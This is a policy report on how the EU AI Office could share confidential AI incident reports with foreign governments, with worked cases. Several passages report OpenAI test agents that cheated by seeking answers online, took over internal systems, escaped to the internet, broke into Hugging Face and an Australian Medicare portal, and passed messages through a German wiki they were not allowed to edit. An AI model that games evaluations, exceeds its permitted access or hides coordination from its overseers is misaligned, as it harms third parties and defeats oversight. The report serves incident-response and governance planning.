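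The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) announced on 24 September that the United States had asked to join two cases at the EU's General Court, one brought by X and one by Musk, in support of annulling the decision. If the court agrees, the US government will normally receive the parties' written arguments, although the court can withhold confidential passages.

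The Republican case against the Digital Services Act starts from the fact that most large platforms have one set of content rules worldwide. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) argues that when the Commission presses a platform to change those rules, it also changes what Americans can say at home. The Commission replies that its rules apply to business in Europe and do not let it punish lawful speech. The Republican argument could easily extend to AI, since a provider that adds safeguards to satisfy the AI Office may add them for American users too.

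The two sides have nonetheless continued to discuss cooperation on AI. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its newest models for everyone in response to a US government ban on foreign access to them. At a G7 lunch days later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen praised American steps to make companies release powerful models responsibly. She compared testing models to testing aircraft before they fly and said she looked forward to working with the United States on it, according to tportal's *Von der Leyen*.

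That month the United States also offered the EU an AI partnership. Investor.bg's *САЩ предлагат на ЕС АІ партньорство*, citing Bloomberg, describes a one-page draft about innovation-friendly regulation, research, and exports of AI products to partner countries. Exchanging warnings about dangerous models was not among its topics. Some EU governments feared the partnership would mostly promote American technology.

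### How Commission documents reached Congress

The House Judiciary Committee, then chaired by the Republican Jim Jordan, began collecting documents about the Commission in February 2025. Its *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025) announced the first eight subpoenas, to companies including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X. Reddit received one in April and OpenAI in November. The committee wanted the companies' communications with foreign governments about what it calls censorship laws.

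In late January 2026, the committee published the Commission's full 183-page decision on X, which the committee had obtained by subpoena. The Commission had not yet released the decision because it first removes companies' secrets and other confidential information. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier declined to comment on what he called "a company's decision to publish" a document about itself.

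A few days later the committee published its own report with about 3,000 pages of evidence, including emails between platforms and Commission officials. The report named about 20 Commission staff, according to ERR's *USA kongressi komitee*, which relays a Politico story. *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe’s Digital Regulations?* (Jahangir and Jackson, 2026) counts nearly 30 people, including members of campaign groups. The committee had mostly blacked out the names of technology companies' employees. Its spokesman said that it had carefully redacted sensitive information but never redacts the names of government officials, and that officials must answer to the public.

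The Commission offered its staff legal and financial help. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission considers possible complaint regarding disclosure of its staff’s personal data*, it was also considering a complaint to a national data protection authority. The complaint would be against the companies that handed over unredacted emails, since the Commission expects companies to "redact sensitive information". The Commission had not made a final decision by 22 May 2026.

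Prabhat Agarwal, who leads enforcement of the Digital Services Act, reportedly told other regulators that colleagues had moved from email to an encrypted app and set messages to delete automatically. The House Judiciary Committee responded in March by reminding ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that the subpoenas also covered new messages, even self-deleting ones (*Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech*, 2026).

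The AI Office could not safely copy this habit, because a provider might sue over confidential information the Office shared. It would need a lasting record of what it sent, to whom and on what legal basis.

It is doubtful whether the subpoenas cover documents that companies send to the AI Office under the AI Act. A letter to TikTok from the House Judiciary Committee (2026) quotes a demand for communications about "foreign censorship laws, regulations, judicial orders, or other government-initiated efforts". The last phrase is broad, but the letter is about speech and does not mention the AI Act. The subpoena to OpenAI concerns content moderation, and Jordan based it on ChatGPT's position under the Digital Services Act, according to MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025).

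A report about an attack on hospitals would be hard to describe as censorship, but a model report's section on harmful manipulation would be much easier to describe that way. A committee could also remove any doubt about what is covered by issuing a new subpoena that named the AI Act.

### Are the two governments' fears justified?

American officials have two main reasons to worry about the American companies' secrets in the AI Office's files. The secrets could leak, and European officials might use them to help European competitors.

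Little evidence suggests that the Commission is careless with American companies' documents. In the X case, it was withholding its decision so that it could remove secrets from the text when Congress published it. But the AI Office is new to holding material as sensitive as a frontier model's weights. When OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May 2026, Politico asked how the Commission would secure it, and The Decoder reports that Regnier gave no specifics.

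The fear of protectionism has some basis in EU policy. At a meeting in Dublin on 13 November 2026, EU leaders discussed both AI safety and how to fund European models, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, took part. Von der Leyen says "tech sovereignty" needs at least €500 billion in investment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The AI Office is responsible for promoting European AI as well as supervising American providers. An American company could therefore make the same complaint about the AI Office as SEP made about the Dutch authorities.

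There is no public case of the AI Office passing an American developer's secrets to a European one. Fear that it might is also a poor reason for Washington to refuse a warning, because receiving the office's information would give US officials a better view of how it treats American companies. They may be more concerned that a formal arrangement would make the AI Act look legitimate.

European officials fear that American recipients will leak their files or use them to fight EU enforcement. The record supports the second fear much more strongly, at least for the Digital Services Act. The House Judiciary Committee used the €120 million X decision to argue that the fine was a pretext for censorship. Jackson and Szóka (2026) go through the text of the decision and reject that reading in *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision*. The State Department imposed visa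 restrictions on people involved in EU digital policy, and the Justice Department is trying to have the X decision annulled.

But these documents came from the companies, and none of the published accounts describes an American agency breaking a promise of secrecy to the Commission. This affects what the AI Office should be willing to send, because withholding an American provider's incident report from CAISI would do little to keep it from Congress, which can demand the provider's own copy.

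A French provider's report, a whistleblower's message and the AI Office's own analysis may exist only in Europe, and Congress could subpoena them if they were sent to Washington. In most emergencies, the office should keep these documents in Europe and send only the practical facts they contain. It should also remove its employees' names from anything it sends and use a shared address for replies, since officials who worry about a US visa ban may hesitate to sign a warning.

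### The new Congress

The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In January the Democrat Jamie Raskin, who has opposed Jordan's campaign against EU rules, is due to take over the Judiciary Committee. Jordan becomes leader of the Republican minority and loses his power to issue subpoenas. The existing subpoenas lapse with the outgoing House, but the committee keeps the documents it has received.

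This should reduce attacks on the Commission from Congress, but it may not make confidential documents safer. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, and Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would have to "plant new forests" for their subpoenas. A committee investigating OpenAI's escaped agents would probably want to see what the company told the AI Office, and might publish the company's report even if its members admire EU regulation.

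The president also keeps control of foreign policy and most of trade policy. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher whom Jordan's committee investigated, told Jahangir and Jackson that Europe would find friends in Congress but that the White House had the "bigger stick". Kenneth Haar of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, thinks Trump might become tougher on the EU because he is weaker at home.

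EU leaders renewed their call for international cooperation at the Dublin meeting, ten days after the elections, though there is no evidence that the election result prompted the call. António Costa, the president of the European Council, argued that experience with the AI Act allows the EU to help shape international standards. He named the G7, the G20 and the United Nations as places to do so, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). Kratsios had already named two of the three as places where the United States resists AI governance. EU leaders plan to return to AI on 5 February 2027.

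### A channel with China, but none with Brussels

The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments from companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press describes it as a promise to "self-police". An auditor might discover a dangerous model before the government does, but the reported terms do not include warnings to other countries.

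France has tried to get a collective commitment by proposing a G7 group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held ministerial meetings on the plan in September and October. She told the French Senate that the United States would not join a statement with the other six countries and asked them to wait for its own assessment. UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relays a Politico report, cites a White House official who called the plan vague and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy, but it quotes no American objection to incident sharing itself. France intends to try again in December, the last month before the United States takes over the G7 presidency.

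After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. It is not clear from these announcements what the two governments would tell each other in an emergency.

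No public report describes an EU-US equivalent, though officials may have unannounced contacts. The closest known parallels are the AI safety talks planned in 2024, which may have ended, and the arrangement between ENISA and CISA, which covers cybersecurity but not other dangers from AI.

The channel with China suggests that the Trump administration will exchange warnings even with a rival, as long as it doesn't have to accept foreign rules. An agreement with the EU would be harder in one respect. The AI Office regulates the American companies that many of its warnings would be about, so US officials might suspect that a warning was the first step towards a fine.

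The Commission could reduce this suspicion by proposing a narrow channel, with a phone number on each side and a version of the emergency form that contained no confidential information. The two sides could agree on this even if they can't agree on how to regulate AI. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* that a grand transatlantic bargain on AI is unfeasible for now. The channel would not require such a bargain or an arrangement under Article 78(5).

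## Sharing through the network of AI safety institutes and with other governments

Hospitals in Australia run the vulnerable software too, and hospitals in Japan or Kenya may run it without anyone in Brussels knowing. The AI Office would lose time contacting every government separately. It already belongs to an international group of safety institutes, but the group has so far worked on how to test AI models, and its founding documents contain no procedure for emergencies.

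### What the Network does

Governments first agreed on the idea of a network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Their statement of intent listed steps that their institutes might take, including monitoring safety incidents and sharing information about models' capabilities and risks "as appropriate". *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the statement set no specific goals or mechanisms.

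The institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office represents the Commission. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations" that plan to work together on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. They may share results from their domestic evaluations, but only "as appropriate".

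In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) links the new name to a "re-focus" on testing and evaluation methods. The United States was still a member, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025), so the AI Office and CAISI shared at least one forum.

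The Network's published work since then has been on evaluation and measurement, in line with its new name. Before the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, members set out what they agreed on and which questions remained open, as described in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that members have also met in Seoul to continue writing down best practice.

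The third joint test, in July 2025, shows what members exchange. They tested AI agents, with one set of tests covering cyberattacks and the other covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, so it had begun to gain the practical experience that Thurnherr and colleagues had found missing a few months earlier.

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) stresses methods as much as results, because small changes in the design of a test can greatly alter the outcome. If one institute gives an agent an hour to break into a server and another gives it a day, they may disagree about whether the agent is dangerous. Agreeing on methods beforehand would help foreign experts interpret a result from Brussels more quickly in an emergency. But the network's members published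 the results of the exercise, and nothing in the Commission's account suggests that they exchanged companies' confidential documents.

### No duty of secrecy and no emergency line

Neither founding document obliges members to keep each other's information confidential or creates an emergency channel. The members only "plan" and "intend" to cooperate. Their later publications deal with testing, so they are unlikely to contain such rules. Membership of the Network therefore does not provide the confidentiality arrangement that Article 78(5) requires. The AI Office would need one with each of the eight members outside the EU, and even then some of their institutes may not count as regulatory authorities.

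The Future Society had asked for more before the San Francisco meeting. In *Safer together*, it suggested protocols for sharing data, evaluating models jointly and communicating in emergencies. It also wanted a secretariat, which could rotate among members, stay in one country or sit within an organisation such as the UN or the OECD. It expected housing the secretariat in such an organisation to bring diplomatic safeguards but also slow procedures, and warned that a permanent host country might seem to dominate the group.

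As coordinator, the United Kingdom is the closest thing the network has to a permanent host. This could make an emergency line easier to set up, because UK AISI already has the technical staff to answer it. The Future Society also cautioned that diplomatic tensions could stop institutes from working together. The White House's request in September 2026 to withhold models from UK AISI was an example of such tensions between two members.

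The Paris Call, a newer declaration on AI safety, deals with warnings more directly. It came out of talks that President Emmanuel Macron of France held with about 50 participants on 9 November 2026. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. They would draw on the Network's work for evaluations and publish non-sensitive results in a common repository. They promised only to study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

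Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the non-binding declaration, along with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, agreed with its contents but said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

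The AI Office is such a regulator, and it could use the companies' promises to ask each signatory for a standing waiver that lets it forward the first report of a serious incident to named governments. A company that had just promised better early warnings would find it awkward to refuse. However, the companies did not make that promise to the EU, and ABC Color lists nobody from the EU institutions among those present.

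### Sharing a test instead of a result

The Network's focus on methods may be useful in an emergency. A test method describes the task a model receives, the tools it may use and how testers score it, while a result shows how a particular company's model performed.

Tests that the AI Office's staff write themselves need not contain any provider's secrets, so Article 78 gives the office little reason to withhold them. Results in a provider's model report are the provider's confidential information, and results from the office's own evaluations under Article 92 probably have similar protection, because the office relied on access that the provider had to grant.

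In the hospital example, the office could build a test in which a model tries to take control of a copy of a hospital server, and send it to the Australian and Japanese institutes. They could run the test on every model they have access to and find out which ones are dangerous. The office would not share any figures from the provider's report. The institutes might also discover that a second company's model can carry out the same attack, which the first company's report could not show.

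The test would not reveal that a customer had already begun to attack hospitals. Building the test might take days, and institutes without special access to a model might underestimate what the model can do. An institute that suddenly receives a test for one hospital program will also guess why, so secrecy would not be complete. The office would also have to leave out the provider's working attack.

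### Thurnherr's three tiers

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) offers the most detailed proposal for deciding what institutes should share. Thurnherr wrote it for UK AISI and CAISI's US predecessor because they had more direct access to leading companies than the Network's other members.

Thurnherr starts with information that would be useful to other members, for instance because it builds trust or saves them work. She then asks whether it might contain sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance other developers' capabilities or endanger national security. If the answer to both questions is no, the institute should share the information by default. If the answer to either is clearly yes, the institute should keep it from the Network for now, but might still share it with a trusted ally. When the answers are unclear, the institute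 should decide case by case.

The right-hand column below applies her tiers to the AI Office.

| Thurnherr's tier | Her examples | Similar material at the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Standards for evaluating models and managing risk, testing software, definitions of incidents, lessons on running an institute | Its own testing tools and its guidance on reporting incidents |
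| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Early research, detailed test methods, forecasts of capabilities, test results shared after a model's release | Results of its own tests, and providers' forecasts of when they will reach the next risk tier |
| "High Trust": keep from the Network, perhaps share with one ally | Test results shared before release, access to unreleased models, weights and other company secrets, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | Most of a model report, access to weights, and reports that someone has stolen a model |

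Detailed test methods are in the middle tier because criminals could use the same techniques that testers use to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Forecasts are also in this tier, partly because a criminal who learns what a future model will be able to do has a reason to steal it. Reports of attacks on AI companies are in the top tier because they can expose weaknesses in the companies' security. Thurnherr thinks institutes could share less detailed versions of these reports.

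She also mentions some less obvious drawbacks. Preparing information to share takes staff time, and an institute may find it hard to correct a strategy it has already announced. If all institutes adopt the same methods, they may all make the same mistakes. This last risk matters for the AI Office because a foreign institute is most useful as a check on a provider's claims if it tests the model in its own way.

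Apart from leaks, Thurnherr mainly worries that UK AISI would lose companies' goodwill by sharing their results. She expects goodwill to matter less if institutes gain powers to compel companies. The AI Office already has such powers, so it might be able to share more than UK AISI can.

Thurnherr leaves the middle tier to each institute's judgement, guided by its country's priorities, but the law gives the AI Office less freedom. To send a confidential forecast from a provider's framework abroad, the AI Office must also meet every condition in Article 78(5), get a waiver, or reduce the forecast to something that is no longer confidential. The middle tier is therefore much smaller for information that providers had to hand over.

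The tiers also have no obvious place for the hospital report. Thurnherr's category of cyber incidents covers attacks on AI companies, but here somebody is using a company's model to attack others. On her criteria, the full report would go in the top tier, since it contains company secrets and explains an attack. A short warning with the name of the software and the signs of an intrusion would go in the middle tier, because it is unclear how much an attacker could learn from it.

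Her criteria account for the benefits of sharing but not for how quickly those benefits disappear. She was writing about routine exchanges, where an institute can wait a month and lose little. In an emergency, the AI Office should also ask what will happen if other governments don't have the information by tomorrow. For the hospital warning, the answer might justify some risk of a leak.

### Agreements between two governments

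Two governments can often share more with each other than with a group of ten, because each needs to trust only one partner. The three arrangements below are recent examples.

| Arrangement | Safety bodies involved | Planned exchanges | Route for sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and Singapore, November 2024 | AI Office, Singapore's media regulator and its safety institute | Best practices, joint tests, benchmarks and research | None known |
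| UK and Canada, October 2026 | UK AISI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods | "Appropriate Five Eyes channels" |
| UK and Norway, November 2026 | UK AISI and AI Norway | Best practices and knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI | None named |

The Singapore arrangement grew out of both sides' work in the Network, according to MDDI. Besides joint tests and research, it covers technical standards and tools for measuring what general-purpose models can do (DataGuidance, 2024). Most of this would fall into Thurnherr's lowest tier. The joint tests might produce results that belong in the middle tier, but without the arrangement's text it is unclear whether the two sides must keep those results secret.

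The British and Canadian institutes plan regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and may lend each other staff. For "sensitive reporting", the two governments intend instead to use Five Eyes channels, which already connect staff with security clearances. The Cabinet Office does not define "sensitive" or give a deadline for passing on a warning.

The EU does not belong to the Five Eyes, but it could divide its information in the same way. The AI Office could discuss methods directly with the Canadian institute and share details that qualify under the EU's classified-information agreement with Canada. Without such a link, the British and Canadian governments may warn each other about an incident without telling the EU, even if the AI Office has the provider's report.

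Canada would be a natural candidate for a confidentiality arrangement. Shortly before 3 December 2026, its government announced that an AI-enabled cyberattack had hit some of its systems. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that the attack affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents in an online export control system. If a provider had told the AI Office about a customer using similar methods, Canadian investigators would want to know. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Ursula von der Leyen has said Europe will work with Canada and others on early warnings and model evaluation.

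The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would be a poor model for an information-sharing agreement, because it creates no legal rights or obligations and the two governments cooperate only as far as their laws, policies and resources allow. It does involve the two countries' cybersecurity agencies in exchanging best practices, so the people who would handle an attack may at least know each other.

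Sharing information with Norway may be easier than with other countries outside the EU, because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area and through it adopts much of the EU's single-market law. If the AI Act applies there, Norwegian authorities might be able to receive information in much the same way as those of a member state. An official should check whether it does before applying the same rules to Norway as to Canada.

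### Two proposals for an international body

In September 2026, leaders put forward two ideas for a permanent body, one from Finland and Norway and the other from Canada.

The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the UN on 21 September. Its 22 signatories include von der Leyen and the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore. The signatories want governments and regional organisations to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

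These tasks would require different information. To set standards, the institution would mainly need test methods and definitions of incidents. To call governments together in time, it would need prompt reports of worrying test results. Verification would probably require the most information, since inspectors might need to see a company's original data or test the model themselves. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compares the institution to the IAEA, which suggests that he has fairly intrusive checks in mind.

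The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has welcomed the appeal. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France, where most of the leading developers are based, did not sign. An institution without them would depend heavily on others for information, and the AI Office could be one of its best sources.

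Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. In April 2026, the Financial Stability Board was itself collecting information from its members about the risks of a frontier AI model, Anthropic's Mythos, so that it could share what it learned with regulators and central bankers, according to Claims Journal (2026).

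A Canadian board that worked this way would need members' assessments more than companies' documents, so the AI Office could describe a danger in its own words and leave out the provider's secrets. But Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has also said that the board would evaluate models before release, which would require access that Thurnherr places in her top tier. American companies would be unlikely to grant that access if their government objected.

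The board has some support in Europe. In the open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to back it. On 3 December, Solomon called for a body to be set up "very quickly" but did not confirm that it would happen. When reporters asked him in September whether Canada was leading international efforts, he pointed to domestic legislation and Canada's funding for research on safer AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026).

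Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, worries that a few companies in Silicon Valley will write the rules to suit themselves. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that he was criticising a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, not Carney's board. But the same danger would arise if the board relied on those companies for its information and experts. Reports that companies must file with the AI Office would give the board a source that the companies control less, although they would still write the reports.

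Both proposals face a legal difficulty in the EU because Article 78(5) allows exchanges with the regulatory authorities of third countries, and an international organisation is not such an authority. The EU could solve this by joining a treaty that sets up the body and provides for the exchange, because treaties that the EU concludes bind its institutions and take precedence over ordinary EU laws. This would take years. Until then, the AI Office could give the body only information that is not confidential or that the provider has agreed to share.

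A board modelled on the Financial Stability Board could help sooner if its members were regulators. The AI Office could then sign the same confidentiality arrangement with each of them, while the board kept a list of contacts and a common warning form. The office would fill in the form once and send it to every member whose jurisdiction had a vulnerable hospital.

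## Two emergencies worked through step by step

There is no public record of the AI Office sending a provider's confidential report to another government during an emergency. The best real case to study is therefore the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, when the Office might have sent one. This section then uses a hypothetical model theft to show how many hours each legal route might take.

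### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit software flaws, with the usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents tried to cheat by looking for the answers online, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find them.

A monitoring tool had already alerted staff on 27 June to agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff found the agents leaving each other messages in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of Artifactory and took it offline. It told the program's developer about the flaw the next day and resumed testing on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

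The table shows what the AI Office could have done at each point. There is no record of the EU sharing information with London or Washington on any of these dates.

| Date | What happened | What the AI Office knew | What it could lawfully have told London or Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face's systems | Apparently nothing | It had nothing to send |
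| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin | The public account | The public account |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, and a day later staff link its agents to the attack | Nothing, unless OpenAI notified it at once | A warning without confidential information, or more with OpenAI's consent |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public statement and perhaps a private notice | The public statement, plus the same as on 20 July |
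| 23 July | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has notified it | The notice, whose contents are not public | The public facts and a summary, or the notice itself with OpenAI's consent |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers publish long reports | Those reports and anything OpenAI had sent privately | The reports, and unpublished details with consent |

The date of OpenAI's private notice is uncertain. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* quotes the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who on 23 July confirmed the notice but gave no details. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July and went public on 21 July. If OpenAI briefed the Commission before publishing, the AI Office found out less than two days before everyone else.

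In that time, the office could have warned other governments that AI agents were using passwords and access keys exposed online to enter companies' systems, even though Article 78 already applied and the office had no known arrangement that would let it use Article 78(5). OpenAI was about to publish anyway, so it might well have agreed to let the office send more.

Secrecy rules would have caused a delay of a few hours at most, whereas OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover that its own agents were responsible. Even a perfect arrangement with the UK would not have shortened that week-long delay.

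London and Washington may have had other sources. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI could also have told CAISI and UK AISI, with which it already works. DW reports that OpenAI had delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, so the company and Washington were in contact about the model. But OpenAI's account of its first response to the attack mentions no government, and there is no public record of whether the company used these contacts.

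### What was still worth sharing after publication

OpenAI's announcement left out some information a foreign government would have wanted. On 24 July neither company had yet published the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). British investigators searching their own servers for traces of the attack would have needed that date, and the AI Office could have asked OpenAI for permission to share it.

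Four days later, OpenAI (2026) updated its announcement to disclose that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the attack. Its technical report refers to one of them only as "Organization 1". A British or American official would want to know whether any of the four was in their country. OpenAI's consent might not have been enough to release the names, because the other companies may have their own claim to confidentiality.

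Some of the first information was also wrong or unclear. On 21 July OpenAI described the more capable of its two models as "pre-release", and a week later it explained that this was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the attack had lasted and, on 30 July, of who had set up one of the outside systems involved. If the AI Office had forwarded the first version, it would have had to send corrections to every recipient. It should therefore keep a list of who has received which version.

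Whether a model is a prototype or already released matters legally because it is disputed whether the AI Act covers testing. But GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, was already available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out. According to OpenAI's report, agents running on GPT-5.6 copied data from a private Hugging Face dataset, so the released model did some of the harm. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

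Even the long reports of 26 August left gaps. OpenAI had asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public account of the earlier signs in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. The AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A foreign government that received OpenAI's documents from Brussels that summer would have had the same incomplete information.

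### The German wiki

Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a dormant German site for software developers, as a message board. The agents were allowed to read the site but not to edit it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reports that four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents.

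The researchers published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). On 7 September, 119 days after the agents' activity began, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report (CNA, *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*). Regnier would not say when the report had arrived.

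However, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier's wording may explain the contradiction. In the remarks that Infobae quotes, he confirms that the Commission has received "an incident report" from OpenAI but does not specify which incident it concerns. He could have meant the report on Hugging Face, but he more likely meant one on the wiki, because he was discussing the wiki at the time and Reuters understood him that way.

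OpenAI might have had no fixed deadline for reporting the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody had shown any measurable harm, and the Code's deadlines depend on harm. The same article notes that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before saying anything in public.

If OpenAI's report reached the AI Office before 4 September, the office could have sent other governments a summary with a request for website owners to look for similar messages. No such summary is on record. Once the researchers had published their findings, the office could send them to anyone.

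### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The public found out on 23 September.

There is no public evidence that the AI Office knew about the case before then. The incident reports the Commission has confirmed are about Hugging Face and probably the German wiki. Virkkunen does not mention Medicare in ECO's account of her November remarks.

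The office should perhaps have known about the breach before the Australian government did. If it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, OpenAI had to report it within five days of learning of it. Even if OpenAI found out only on 31 August, the report was due by 5 September, five days before OpenAI told the Australian government. But it is unclear whether a provider must report a breach that affects only a country outside the EU.

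If the office had received such a report, it could have told the Australian government which portal to check and roughly when the agent had entered. Most of that would be Australia's own information, which OpenAI could hardly claim as a trade secret. The office could also have asked OpenAI whether it had told the Australian government yet, which might have been enough to make it do so sooner.

### An invented case: the theft of a model

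The rest of this example is fictional. Company B, a European developer, sells a powerful AI model in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. Tests show that the model can find and exploit flaws in common business software. On a Tuesday morning, Company B discovers that thieves have copied the model's weights.

The British and American governments have no testing agreement with Company B, so they depend on the company or the AI Office for a warning. Company B's American competitors could hear about the theft before either government if Company B had joined the agreement described in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Under that agreement, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others share information about threats, including unauthorised access to their models.

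In the hospital example, the office could protect the provider by leaving out its name. That is harder here, because the theft itself is the company's most damaging secret and few companies have a model this capable. Governments also need the model's name and size so they can ask hosting companies to look for customers who are suddenly renting enough advanced chips to run it. They do not need to know how the thieves got in, so neither version below includes this.

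All the durations in the next table are assumptions, in hours. In the first column, the office has no arrangement and has prepared little. In the second, the Commission has signed arrangements with both governments, each with an emergency procedure. An arrangement with Washington is much less likely in practice.

| Step | Without an arrangement | With an arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Company B reports the theft after discovering it | 6 | 6 |
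| Staff read the report and decide that it is an emergency | 4 | 2 |
| Lawyers choose a legal route | 8 | 0 |
| Staff write the warning | 4 | 1 |
| Company B comments on the text | 12 | 3 |
| A senior official approves it | 4 | 1 |
| Delivery to London | 2 | 1 |
| Delivery to Washington | 6 | 1 |
| **Total to London** | **40** | **14** |
| **Total to Washington** | **44** | **14** |

### The first 72 hours without an arrangement

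Hour 0 is the moment Company B discovers the theft.

| Hour | Decision | Legal route | Recipient | Content sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Company B reports the theft | Article 55 | AI Office | First incident report |
| 10 | The office declares an emergency and asks for a waiver | Provider's consent | Company B | Draft waiver naming UK AISI and CAISI |
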